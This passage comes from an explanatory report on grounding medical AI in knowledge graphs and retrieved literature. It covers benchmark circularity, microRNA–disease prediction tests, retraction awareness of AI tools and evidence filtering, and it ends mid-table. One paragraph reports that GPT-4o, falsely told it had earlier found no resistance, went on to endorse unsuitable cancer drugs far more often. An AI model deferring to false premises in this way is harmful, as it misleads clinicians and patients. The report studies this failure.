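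The team tried two remedies. The model first wrote out its reasoning, which the software used to search for better passages, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The benchmarks contain 2,374 questions, and the 1,278 clinical cases were published in *JAMA*, a medical journal.

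| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary retrieval | Benchmarks, improved retrieval | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Better retrieval helped every model, but the gain over no retrieval shrank as the models got stronger, and for GPT-5.4 it disappeared. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the information in common medical sources, while irrelevant passages can still interfere with their answers. This fits the PrimeKG result and has the same limitation, since exam questions and published cases rarely depend on a guideline that changed last month or on a hospital's own records.

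GPT-5.4 is the newest model these teams tested both with and without retrieval. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably have even less to gain from retrieval on questions of this kind. It is harder to guess whether they are better at rejecting false records, because the most accurate model in the *MedMisBench* tests was far from the most resistant.

### Clinical retrieval tools against general models

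Doctors usually encounter retrieval in finished products. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Vishwanath and colleagues compared two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on MedQA and on HealthBench, which grades written answers against criteria set by physicians.

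| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real questions from doctors without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the general models. The two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

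Some MedQA gaps are tiny. Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru reran GPT-5.2 on a matched set of 500 questions and got 90.0%, which would cut its lead over OpenEvidence from 4.6 points to 0.4. They also concluded that the HealthBench scores came from an easier version of the benchmark. On the full version, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5, and even the benchmark's ideal answers scored about 47. If all five systems were tested on the easier version, their ranking could still be right.

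*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the public dispute that the study caused. Peer reviewers worried that the general models had been trained on the benchmark answers, so the researchers added the 100 real questions. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and hadn't disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

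A second comparison, by contrast, favored OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare OpenEvidence's answer with a newer model's (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8) on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate 25 percentage points more often than they rated it less accurate. On questions from HealthBench, the margin was 14 points.

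OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions, ran the surveys and paid the physicians, about half of whom had OpenEvidence accounts. Its largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. The physicians in that analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations, so they were judging how well sourced an answer sounded. The lead was similar among physicians who did see the citations.

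Neither study can isolate the effect of grounding. A clinical tool and a general model differ in the underlying model, instructions and writing style as well as in retrieval, and OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't publish how their tools work. A weak model with excellent retrieval could do worse than a strong model with none. The expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues is better evidence because it changed only the retrieval.

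General models have also improved quickly. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that they gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2% to 10% of its clinical questions, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 58% for a tool that ran new comparative studies on demand. Those results were a good argument for grounding in 2024, but they can't be applied to models that now score above 90% on MedQA.

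### Checking a draft against a database

*KGARevion*, from the Harvard group of Marinka Zitnik, who also worked on PrimeKG, describes a system that checks a model's draft against a database, as GeneAgent does. The model first writes triples that seem relevant to the question. A version of the model fine-tuned on a knowledge graph then checks whether each triple is correct. The system revises the triples that fail and answers from those that pass.

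The lab reports that KGARevion was over 5.2% more accurate than 15 other models on existing medical benchmarks, and 10.4% more accurate on three harder sets of questions the lab had compiled. These comparisons are with other systems, so they don't measure the effect of the check alone. GeneAgent's counts of supported and refuted claims don't either, because they measure only how often the drafts agreed with its databases.

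Consider a yes-or-no claim that the database covers, and a checker that always sides with the database.

| | Record is right | Record is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | Answer stays right | Checker makes the answer wrong |
| Draft is wrong | Checker corrects the answer | Answer stays wrong and looks verified |

The final answer is right whenever the record is right, regardless of the draft's quality. Suppose the model alone is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent of the database's. If 95% of the records are right, the check corrects 28.5% of all answers and turns another 3.5% from right to wrong. If only 30% of the records are right, it corrects 9% and turns 49% from right to wrong.

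In practice, the model's errors and the database's are related, because the model was trained on many of the papers that the curators read. More cases therefore fall in the bottom right of the table, where the model and the database share a mistake. If a draft links gene X to depression, the check will find the 2003 record and pass the claim.

Database checks are much better at catching claims that a model invents. If a model makes up an interaction between two genes, the database will probably have no record of it, and the system can flag the claim. But the system can also flag a true finding that curators haven't yet entered. KGARevion tries to avoid this by having its fine-tuned model judge links that are missing from the graph, but that model learned to recognize plausible links from the graph's existing entries.

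The quality of a knowledge graph affects how well it can be used to check a model's claims. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested this by damaging the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of linked medical terms. The checker's performance fell when the researchers deleted 20% of the entities or inserted random false links amounting to 20%. False records in real databases could do more damage than random ones, because a model is much more likely to mention a discredited candidate gene than a link between a toe fracture and a lung protein.

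### The case for grounding

One clear benefit of grounding, when the records are sound, is that models make up fewer facts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026) asked five models 150 questions about drugs, genes and the brain, with and without the ability to query knowledge graphs. Without the graphs, 7% of GPT-5.1's answers and 30% of those from BioGPT, an older biomedical model, contained an invented claim. They report that the graphs reduced this rate for every model, but they tabulate the rates only for models without them.

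Accuracy rose too, especially on multi-step questions. GPT-5.1 went from 80% to 88% on those, while Llama 3 stayed at 55%, often because it wrote queries that ran but joined the wrong entities. However, the answer key came from the same graphs, and the team counted any claim missing from them as invented, even if it was true. A false claim that the graphs contained would not count as invented.

Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026), in *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, tested GPT-5.4 on 80 invented scenarios about heart disease, using a small graph of 257 claims. With the plain links, 25.9% of the causal claims in its answers had no support in the graph. The figure was 11.4% when the links came with causal pathways, evidence grades, sources and safety information. This is a reason to keep the labels that PrimeKG's builders dropped.

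GPT-5.4 chose the right treatment most often with no graph, in 94.8% of scenarios, compared with 88.6% with the fullest records. The published figures imply that all nine of its errors with the fullest records came from scenarios designed to have incomplete evidence. In those scenarios it always recognised that the evidence was insufficient but never chose the treatment in the answer key. A doctor might well prefer that to a confident choice, so the drop in accuracy is probably not a strong argument against grounding.

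Grounding also makes references easier to trace. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, 88.9% of the references that GPT-4o gave with retrieval came from the retrieved passages, so a reader could find them. The model supplied the rest itself, and the researchers could not verify 13.3% of a sample of those that they checked by hand. For Llama-3.1-8B, 64.9% came from the passages, and the researchers could not verify 77.2% of the others they checked. A real reference may still be irrelevant, as more than half of the cited passages were, but a reader who has the paper can look up how many people took part.

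The clearest benefit is access to facts newer than the model. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this with 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026. Without any database, the models matched about 84% of them to the right disease, partly because drug names contain clues. For example, drugs whose names end in "-penem" belong to a family of antibiotics. The name pivekimab sunirine gives no hint that the drug treats a rare blood cancer, and the models got it right only once in 12 attempts without the graph but answered correctly with it.

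A failed replication can also be a new fact to a model. If two large studies failed to replicate a finding about gene X after a model's training ended, the model could learn of them only from an outside source. Models readily accepted fictional entries, which suggests that they would also accept this correction if someone had recorded it.

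## Benchmarks whose answer keys come from the same databases

Sarabadani and colleagues found that knowledge graphs made models more accurate, but they marked the answers against those same graphs. This scoring is circular because it measures faithfulness to the database, which readers can easily mistake for truth. Suppose a grounded system retrieves the record linking gene X to depression and repeats it. If the benchmark's answer key comes from the same database, or from another that took the claim from the same 2003 paper, the answer counts as correct. A system that said two large studies had found no link would be marked wrong.

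### Predicting links between microRNAs and diseases

Researchers have written dozens of programs that predict which microRNAs are linked to which diseases. Most train and test on HMDD, a database in which a single positive paper is enough for an entry. *MFCAMNet*, a recent example, calls HMDD the "recognized gold-standard benchmark".

In the usual test, researchers split the microRNA–disease pairs recorded in HMDD into five parts, train the program on four, and check whether it recovers the fifth. They also need pairs that should get low scores. HMDD doesn't record negative results, so they pick these at random from the pairs it doesn't list.

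Sui, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *EMGMDA* an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.974 for their program on version 3.2 of HMDD. This means the program would rank a recorded pair above an unrecorded one about 97% of the time, not that 97% of its predictions are true. Sui and colleagues note that a missing entry reflects a lack of evidence at the time and doesn't prove that there is no link.

The random pairs make the test easier than it looks. Version 2.0, as these programs generally use it, has 5,430 links among 495 microRNAs and 383 diseases, under 3% of the 189,585 possible pairs. A recorded pair often includes a heavily studied microRNA or disease, such as miR-21 or breast cancer, while a random unrecorded pair tends to join two obscure ones. A program can therefore score well by learning which microRNAs and diseases are heavily studied. *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated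 classification performance* warns that such differences between the two groups can make results over-optimistic.

Testing on equal numbers of recorded and unrecorded pairs also makes the program look more precise than it would be on the full table. At its chosen threshold on version 2.0, EMGMDA flagged about 92% of the recorded pairs and, judging by its published precision, about 12% of the unrecorded ones. The full table has 34 unrecorded pairs for every recorded one, so at the same rates only about 18% of the flagged pairs would be recorded. Some of the others could be real links that nobody has studied, but the test can't identify them.

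Answers can also leak into the training data. Many programs treat two microRNAs as similar if they share recorded diseases. One measure that Liang, Yu and Luo (2019), in *Adaptive multi-view multi-label learning for identifying disease-associated candidate miRNAs*, use is

similarity = exp(−β‖IP(mᵢ) − IP(mⱼ)‖²),

where IP(m) is a microRNA's row of ones and zeros for recorded and unrecorded diseases, and β sets how fast similarity falls as the rows differ. Suppose two microRNAs both have entries for asthma and the researchers hide one of the entries for testing. If they computed the similarity beforehand, it still reflects the hidden entry and nudges the program towards the answer. *MuCoMiD* (2021) warns about leakage from similarity scores that researchers download ready-made. Sui and colleagues removed the test entries from their association matrix before training.

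Even without leakage, a program can score well by learning the literature's mistakes. If burst red cells make miR-16 look like a marker for several diseases, the same error will probably produce false entries for other diseases. A program that predicts those entries will be marked correct.

### When part of the answer key is false

Suppose a test has 1,000 recorded pairs, of which 300 (an illustrative figure) are false, and 1,000 unrecorded pairs, none of which is a real link. One program has learned to predict which pairs get recorded, so it flags 90% of the recorded pairs, true or false, and 10% of the unrecorded ones. A second program flags exactly the 700 real links.

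| Program | Accuracy against the answer key | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned what gets recorded | 90% | 78% |
| Knows which links are real | 85% | 100% |

The benchmark puts the worse program first.

The AUC has a similar ceiling. A program that ranked pairs only by whether the link is real would put the 700 real links above every unrecorded pair. It would rank the 300 false ones above unrecorded pairs only by chance, getting half of those comparisons wrong, for an AUC of 0.85. If a share *f* of the recorded pairs is false, the program's AUC would be 1 − *f*/2, so it could reach 0.974 only if no more than about 5% of the entries were false. Given how poorly microRNA markers have replicated, it is more likely that the best programs have partly learned which pairs get recorded.

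Ordinary scoring also penalises a program for giving a false entry a low score. Pallez and colleagues used low-scoring entries to look for errors in HMDD, as did *Prediction of miRNA-disease associations with a vector space model* (2016), but a benchmark would count every such low score as the program's mistake.

### Checking predictions against other databases and later entries

Developers often support their scores by looking up new predictions in another database. In *DANE-MDA*, Ji, You and colleagues (2021) looked up their program's top 50 microRNA predictions for each of breast, colon and lung cancer and found 140 of the 150 in dbDEMC or miR2Disease. Of the 47 matches for colon cancer, 46 were in dbDEMC alone. That database lists microRNAs whose levels differ in cancer datasets, so a match doesn't show that the microRNA plays any part in the disease.

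The group that runs HMDD published a harder test in *Benchmark of computational methods for predicting microRNA-disease associations* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2019). They tested 36 programs trained on version 2.0 of the database on 7,178 links that first appeared in version 3.1. They scored the programs by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is low when many of a program's top-ranked pairs are unrecorded. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of pairs that are recorded, here a few hundredths.

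The best of the 36 programs scored 0.311, and only 13 exceeded 0.2. One of the 36 had reported an AUC above 0.9 in the usual test. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the newer one is a much better guide to how many wrong leads a user would get. Scores were four to five times higher for diseases with many recorded microRNAs than for those with few, partly because there were more links to find.

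When Huang and colleagues counted only causal links, the best score fell to 0.120, partly because there were only a third as many links to find. But the best of the 36 programs in the study also barely beat chance at separating causal links from the rest. *DNI-MDCAP*, a later program designed for causal links, reached an AUC of 0.889 at separating them from pairs with no recorded association. Its causal labels still came from HMDD, so a link based on an experiment with an unnatural dose of miR-34a could count as a right answer.

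Testing a program on later entries stops it from seeing the answers in advance, but it may still score well just by predicting what researchers will publish. Those predictions could help a laboratory see where its field is heading, but not which links will replicate.

### Language models marked against the literature

Some tests of language models take their answers from the same database that supplies the model's hints. *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes KG-CoI, which helps a model guess how two entities, such as a chemical and a gene, are related. The team hid 200 of the links in PubTator 3, a graph of relations extracted from papers, and added 100 pairs that had no link. For each pair, the model had to answer "stimulate", "inhibit" or "no relation". The rest of the graph supplied the hints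 and was also used to check for hallucinations, by calculating the share of the model's reasoning steps that matched a link in the graph.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73.3% with a plain question to 86.0% with KG-CoI, but only to 74.7% when the team removed the graph's hints. The graph clearly helped to recover its own missing links, but it is harder to say whether the answers were true. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned that carbon tetrachloride causes liver injury and that the gene SLC17A5 is associated with liver disease, so the chemical must stimulate the gene. This answer matched the key, but the reasoning doesn't establish it. Without the graph, GPT-4o said there was no direct evidence of an interaction and was marked wrong.

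The answer key can also treat a disputed relation as settled. The team accepted a link if the opposite relation had less than half as many papers, so ten papers for "stimulate" and four for "inhibit" would make "stimulate" the only right answer. The hallucination check did not always track accuracy either. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 73.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 79.3% with KG-CoI, while the share of verified steps fell from 35% to 31%.

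The same team's next benchmark, TruthHypo, fixed some of these problems. In *Toward Reliable Biomedical Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave models only older papers and links, and took the answers from papers too new for the models to have seen in training. They also required more than one article to support each link. But several articles can share a mistake, and an answer of "no relation" still means only that the graph has no link. GPT-4o scored 61.8% on its own and 67.0% with both the older graph and older abstracts, while Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 43.2% to 39.6% with the same additions.

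The team's hallucination detector, KnowHD, splits a model's reasoning into claims and calculates the share that the older sources support. On chemical–gene questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0% of the time overall and 72.8% when KnowHD found support for more than 80% of its claims. This is evidence that answers with well-grounded reasoning are more likely to match what later papers report.

The evidence that groundedness predicts truth is weaker. Two experts compared 54 pairs of hypotheses and chose the better-grounded one as more likely to be true 59% of the time (p = 0.027). That p-value fits a one-sided test on 108 independent judgements, but both experts judged the same 54 pairs. They also judged only plausibility, since nobody tested the hypotheses experimentally.

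Hamed and Lee (2025), in *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*, used a much looser standard. They had ChatGPT generate thousands of disease–drug, disease–gene and disease–symptom pairs, and counted a pair as verified if both terms appeared in at least one PubMed abstract. For abstracts from 2020 to 2024, 90% of the drug pairs, 89% of the gene pairs and 62% of the symptom pairs met this standard.

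An abstract reporting that a drug had failed would count as verification, and one that mentioned the drug and the disease for unrelated reasons would also count. ChatGPT's sample output paired breast cancer with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and asthma with zidovudine, an HIV drug. Hamed and Lee say they didn't examine what the abstracts said about each pair, and that pairs found in only one abstract may mostly be coincidences. The rates for drugs and genes therefore show only that most pairs have been mentioned together, which would also be true of nearly every discredited candidate gene and its disease.

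### Cancer drugs and resistance mutations

Some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug that helps other patients. *From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) tests whether language models take this into account. It uses 1,464 cases in which one of five curated databases lists a mutation as causing resistance to a drug. Each question describes a patient with metastatic cancer, names the mutation and a proposed drug, and asks whether the drug is a suitable choice. An answer counts as endorsing the drug if it strongly recommends it or says to consider it.

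The researchers also asked about mutations that the databases list as making tumours sensitive to a drug, because a model that endorses every drug would fail the resistance cases regardless of the mutation. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, came close to doing this. In cases from CIViC, the study's main database, it endorsed 81.4% of the drugs for resistant tumours and 82.3% of those for sensitive ones.

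The measured failure rate depended heavily on the database. The table shows how often four models endorsed a drug even though the database listed resistance to it. The last column covers the CIViC cases in which another database, OncoKB, independently lists resistance to the same drug.

| Model | CIViC (312 cases) | Cancer Genome Interpreter (113 cases) | CIViC cases that OncoKB confirms (41 cases) |
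|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 27.4% | 46.3% |

o4-mini appears to ignore resistance in more than a fifth of cases when tested against CIViC, but almost never when tested against the Cancer Genome Interpreter. Some of the gap may reflect how hard the cases are, since the two databases contain mostly different ones. But OncoKB had assessments for 175 of the CIViC cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. Although OncoKB didn't necessarily contradict CIViC on the other 134, when a model endorses a drug in one of them, the mistake could be in the model's answer or in CIViC. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better on the confirmed cases, so a doubtful answer key can't explain all of the failures.

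Models were also worse at telling resistance from sensitivity when the evidence was weaker. Ashrafi and Daneshjou don't think the models were sensibly discounting weak evidence, because even at the weakest level of evidence, the models endorsed drugs more often for sensitive tumours than for resistant ones. But a model that partly discounted weak evidence in both directions would show the same pattern.

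Some database entries would have made the answer key wrong, so a model could have lost marks for recommending the right drug. For example, a simple extraction lists olaparib as unsuitable for tumours with BRCA1 mutations, though doctors use it to treat them. The original entry concerned secondary mutations that appear later. Ashrafi and Daneshjou filtered out entries with such conditions and those that named no specific mutation, which halved the cases from the Cancer Genome Interpreter and left 20 of the 88 from another database.

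In another test, Ashrafi and Daneshjou gave seven models the database entry that supplied the answer. The models' rates of endorsing drugs for resistant tumours fell to between 6.1% and 23.1%, and most of the remaining endorsements were a cautious "consider". The researchers acknowledge that this is close to giving the models the answer key. The test shows that models use a record when they have it, but they might have followed a wrong one just as readily. When the researchers falsely told GPT-4o that it had earlier found no resistance, its endorsement rate rose from 60.5% to 95.2%. Claude Opus 5's rose by only 7.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

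The study has other limits. No clinician answered the questions or checked the answer key. The researchers' planned test gave weak results at best. After seeing those results, they chose their main comparison, which matches resistant and sensitive cases by gene and strength of evidence. The 41 confirmed cases involve only eight genes. The questions also leave out earlier treatments. Some of the drugs would never be used for the cancer in question, so a model could reject them without considering the mutation.

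### Better answer keys

Developers have good reasons to use curated answer keys. Nobody can run thousands of experiments for every new program, and Huang and colleagues note that collecting new links by hand takes so much work that developers' own test sets covered only a few diseases or microRNAs.

An imperfect key can still rank programs correctly if its errors are random. If 30% of the answers in a yes-or-no key are wrong, programs that are really 90% and 70% accurate score 66% and 58%, by the same arithmetic as for the L1000 match rate. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when a program has trained on the database behind the key or retrieves from it, because its answers then contain the same errors as the key.

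Large replication studies could provide a more independent answer key. For example, a test could use the nine schizophrenia variants that had significant results in pooled candidate-gene studies and were later compared with a large GWAS. A system that repeated the pooled findings would be clearly right about only four. King and colleagues similarly tested genetic evidence against later drug successes. For language models, the replications should be newer than the training data, or the model may have memorized the results.

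Laboratory experiments are better still, though slower. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which a language model proposed drug combinations for breast cancer and laboratory tests confirmed some of them. Researchers who run such tests need to report the failures too, as Kern and colleagues did for predicted microRNA targets. Existing measurements can also serve as an answer key. Zheng and colleagues compared chains of database entries with measured gene activity and found that the chains did little better than guessing. Checking the chains against another database might never have revealed this.

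Questions about refuted claims would most directly test whether a system can reject a bad database record. The 20 Brugada syndrome genes that ClinGen's experts marked as disputed could supply some, but a model that rejects every claim would get full marks on a test made only of disputed claims. The test would also need sound claims, preferably about the same genes. APOE, for example, has a well-replicated link to Alzheimer's disease and a link to depression that failed to replicate. A model that accepted both links or rejected both would get half the marks.

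## Whether AI systems notice weak evidence, and methods that help them

A model must have information about the failed replications, or detect that the original studies were weak, to reject APOE's link to depression while accepting its link to Alzheimer's disease. Retracted papers are the easiest test of whether a model detects weak evidence, because retractions are public and dated.

### Recognising retracted papers from memory

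*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could identify 161 retracted articles as retracted from their titles and abstracts, without searching the web. The articles were among the retracted papers with the most online attention, and all had been retracted well before the models' training data ended. Even so, GPT-OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B missed 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B missed 88%. When a model correctly identified a retraction, the reason it gave was usually at least partly wrong.

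The models rarely reported a retraction that had not happened. Thelwall also asked them about 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, this time supplying the full text. They wrongly reported a retraction 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers. About 47,000 other answers were missing or in the wrong format. When given only titles and abstracts, the models made this mistake 28 times in about the same number of usable answers.

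When a model flags a paper as retracted, the flag is informative but not conclusive. On average, the models recognised 15% of the famous retractions and wrongly flagged about 0.06% of the sound abstracts. At these rates, if journals had retracted one paper in 500, only about a third of the flagged papers would actually have been retracted. The share would probably be lower for obscure papers.

Asking a model to look for faults doesn't solve the problem, because a model that finds fault with nearly every paper can't help a system decide which ones to trust. Thelwall asked the same models whether the articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT-OSS for 58% to 95%. Thelwall checked 30 articles and found plausible errors in only two, and wasn't sure about those.

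Missing notices in the training data may partly explain why models don't know about retractions. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. The estimate relies on an AI model's reading of 145 papers, and Gracia didn't test whether the missing notices cause wrong answers about science.

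### Retracted papers in literature search tools

A tool that searches the literature could check whether a paper has been retracted, but many don't. For *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre searched for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher clearly marked the retraction. SciSpace returned the paper without a warning, and when asked about a retraction, its chatbot replied that the paper didn't discuss one. Consensus also gave no warning, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit's summary omitted the retraction, though its text and PDF views showed it.

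That was a single paper, and results vary between papers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay ran a similar check on another retracted paper and found that Elicit's paper search flagged the retraction, while SciSpace and several other tools summarised the study without mentioning it.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 15 retracted articles, 13 of them medical. One was a heavily cited 2008 paper that proposed microRNA signatures for diagnosing ovarian cancer. For each article, the team asked every AI tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the retracted paper, and say whether it had been retracted and why.

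| Tool (free version, mid-2025) | All five answers correct, out of 15 articles | Retracted article in the topic overview without a warning, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools made for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, the clinical tool, covered only 13 of the articles and got all five answers right for two of them, although it did well on the topic overviews. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The overview scores may make some tools look better than they are, because a tool could leave out a retracted paper by not finding it.

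Better search can make the problem worse. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may not reflect caution.

### Judging small and low-quality studies

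Most weak studies are never retracted, so a model has to judge them by their size and design. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested this with MedEvidence, 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Cochrane combines the trials of a treatment and grades how certain the result is. The team gave 24 models the abstracts or full texts of the trials the reviewers had used. The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

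The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60%. Models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, often choosing a definite answer instead. They also matched the reviewers less often when the evidence was weaker. A prompt that told the models to describe each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence didn't change this pattern. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scepticism toward low-quality findings.

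One of their comparisons is weaker than it looks because the team used DeepSeek V3 both to answer the questions and to judge which answer each trial supported. The model was right 92% of the time when every trial, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. If the model misread a trial, that trial would count as contradicting the reviewers' answer, and the model would then probably get the full question wrong for the same reason.

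Those models are now old, but a newer one has a related problem. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat two papers from one clinical trial as two independent studies. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the initial evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

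When asked which addition was independent, GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when asked separately to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. These are only three cases, since the repeated attempts used the same material, but they show that a model can double-count evidence even when it can tell that two papers share a source.

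A database record often gives even less to judge by, sometimes only the claim. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale from the wording alone. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical program that read the models' internal activity did better, with a median AUC of 0.72, but it relied largely on wording and didn't carry over to new topics or grading systems.

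The task may have been nearly impossible. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and each grade depended on how the trial's automated quality score compared with other trials' scores. A doctor who saw only a sentence about the result couldn't have worked out the grade either. The study is therefore better evidence that models need details of the research than that they can't use those details.

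Telling a model to be sceptical helps only a little. When Mo and colleagues, who had replaced real treatments in trial reports with absurd ones, added a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the absurd treatments still raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Telling the models that they were experienced clinicians and Cochrane reviewers made no difference. Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often.

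### Live retraction checks

A literature tool, like a database, can check its papers against a list of retractions and remove or label any match. The clearest evidence that this works comes from MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). In June 2025, its reporters asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited five. Both tests used the same 21 papers, so the improvement may be smaller on others.

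Most retractions should be easy to look up. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. But Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that an accurate list has to be compiled by hand and that nobody has the resources for a comprehensive one.

Removing retracted papers loses a small number of true findings. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the training collection, retraction notices cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, neither of which makes a result false. Labelling such papers instead keeps their findings available, which matters most for a rare disease with only a handful of papers.

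The main weakness of such checks is that they catch little. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems by 1 minus the share of their supporting citations that are retracted and carry no warning. It notes that a system that cites broadly may often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. That score corresponds to about one retracted citation in 500. In the earlier illustration of candidate-gene research, 495 of 501 positive findings were false. If journals retracted those at the same rate, a perfect check would remove about one of the 495.

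### Predicting which papers journals will retract

In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) describe a detector of the same name, meant to identify bad papers before a journal acts. It is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 biomedical articles, about a quarter of them retracted. It takes an article's title, abstract and authors' names, along with ratings of the authors' citation records, their institutions and the journal, then predicts whether the article is retracted and explains why.

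The retraction detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of retracted papers it catches with the share of its warnings that are right, was 76.2 on five test sets. The best competing program scored 66.9. But about 31% of the test articles were retracted. If both shares were 76%, the detector would wrongly flag about 11% of sound papers. At that rate, if only one paper in 500 were retracted, about one warning in 70 would be right. More of its warnings would be right in a batch of papers from a suspected paper mill, where the share of bad papers is much higher.

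A system that discarded every flagged paper would therefore lose about a tenth of the sound ones. Less-known researchers would probably lose the most, because reputation raises the ratings. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to reduce this bias and found that doing so made the detector less accurate. If only one small clinic has studied a rare disease, the system could discard the only evidence.

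Pub-Guard-LLM's explanations also need caution, because the team created its training examples by telling a larger model to argue firmly for why each retracted article should be retracted. Pub-Guard-LLM therefore learned to argue for a verdict it was given. Its accuracy scores measure only how well it predicts retraction, not whether a medical AI system gives better answers after using it or whether it can identify an honestly conducted study that won't replicate.

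### Filtering by evidence level

Filtering removes weak evidence before the model answers. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores each retrieved article from 1 to 7 by publication type, adds as much as one point if the article is recent, and has a language model assess features such as randomisation and bias. It then removes articles that disagree too much with the rest, unless their reliability scores are high enough. Finally, it favours studies of people similar to the patient in the question.

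The table shows accuracy on 300 MedQA questions. The last two columns give each method's best result from four settings.

| Model | No articles | Unfiltered articles | META-RAG |
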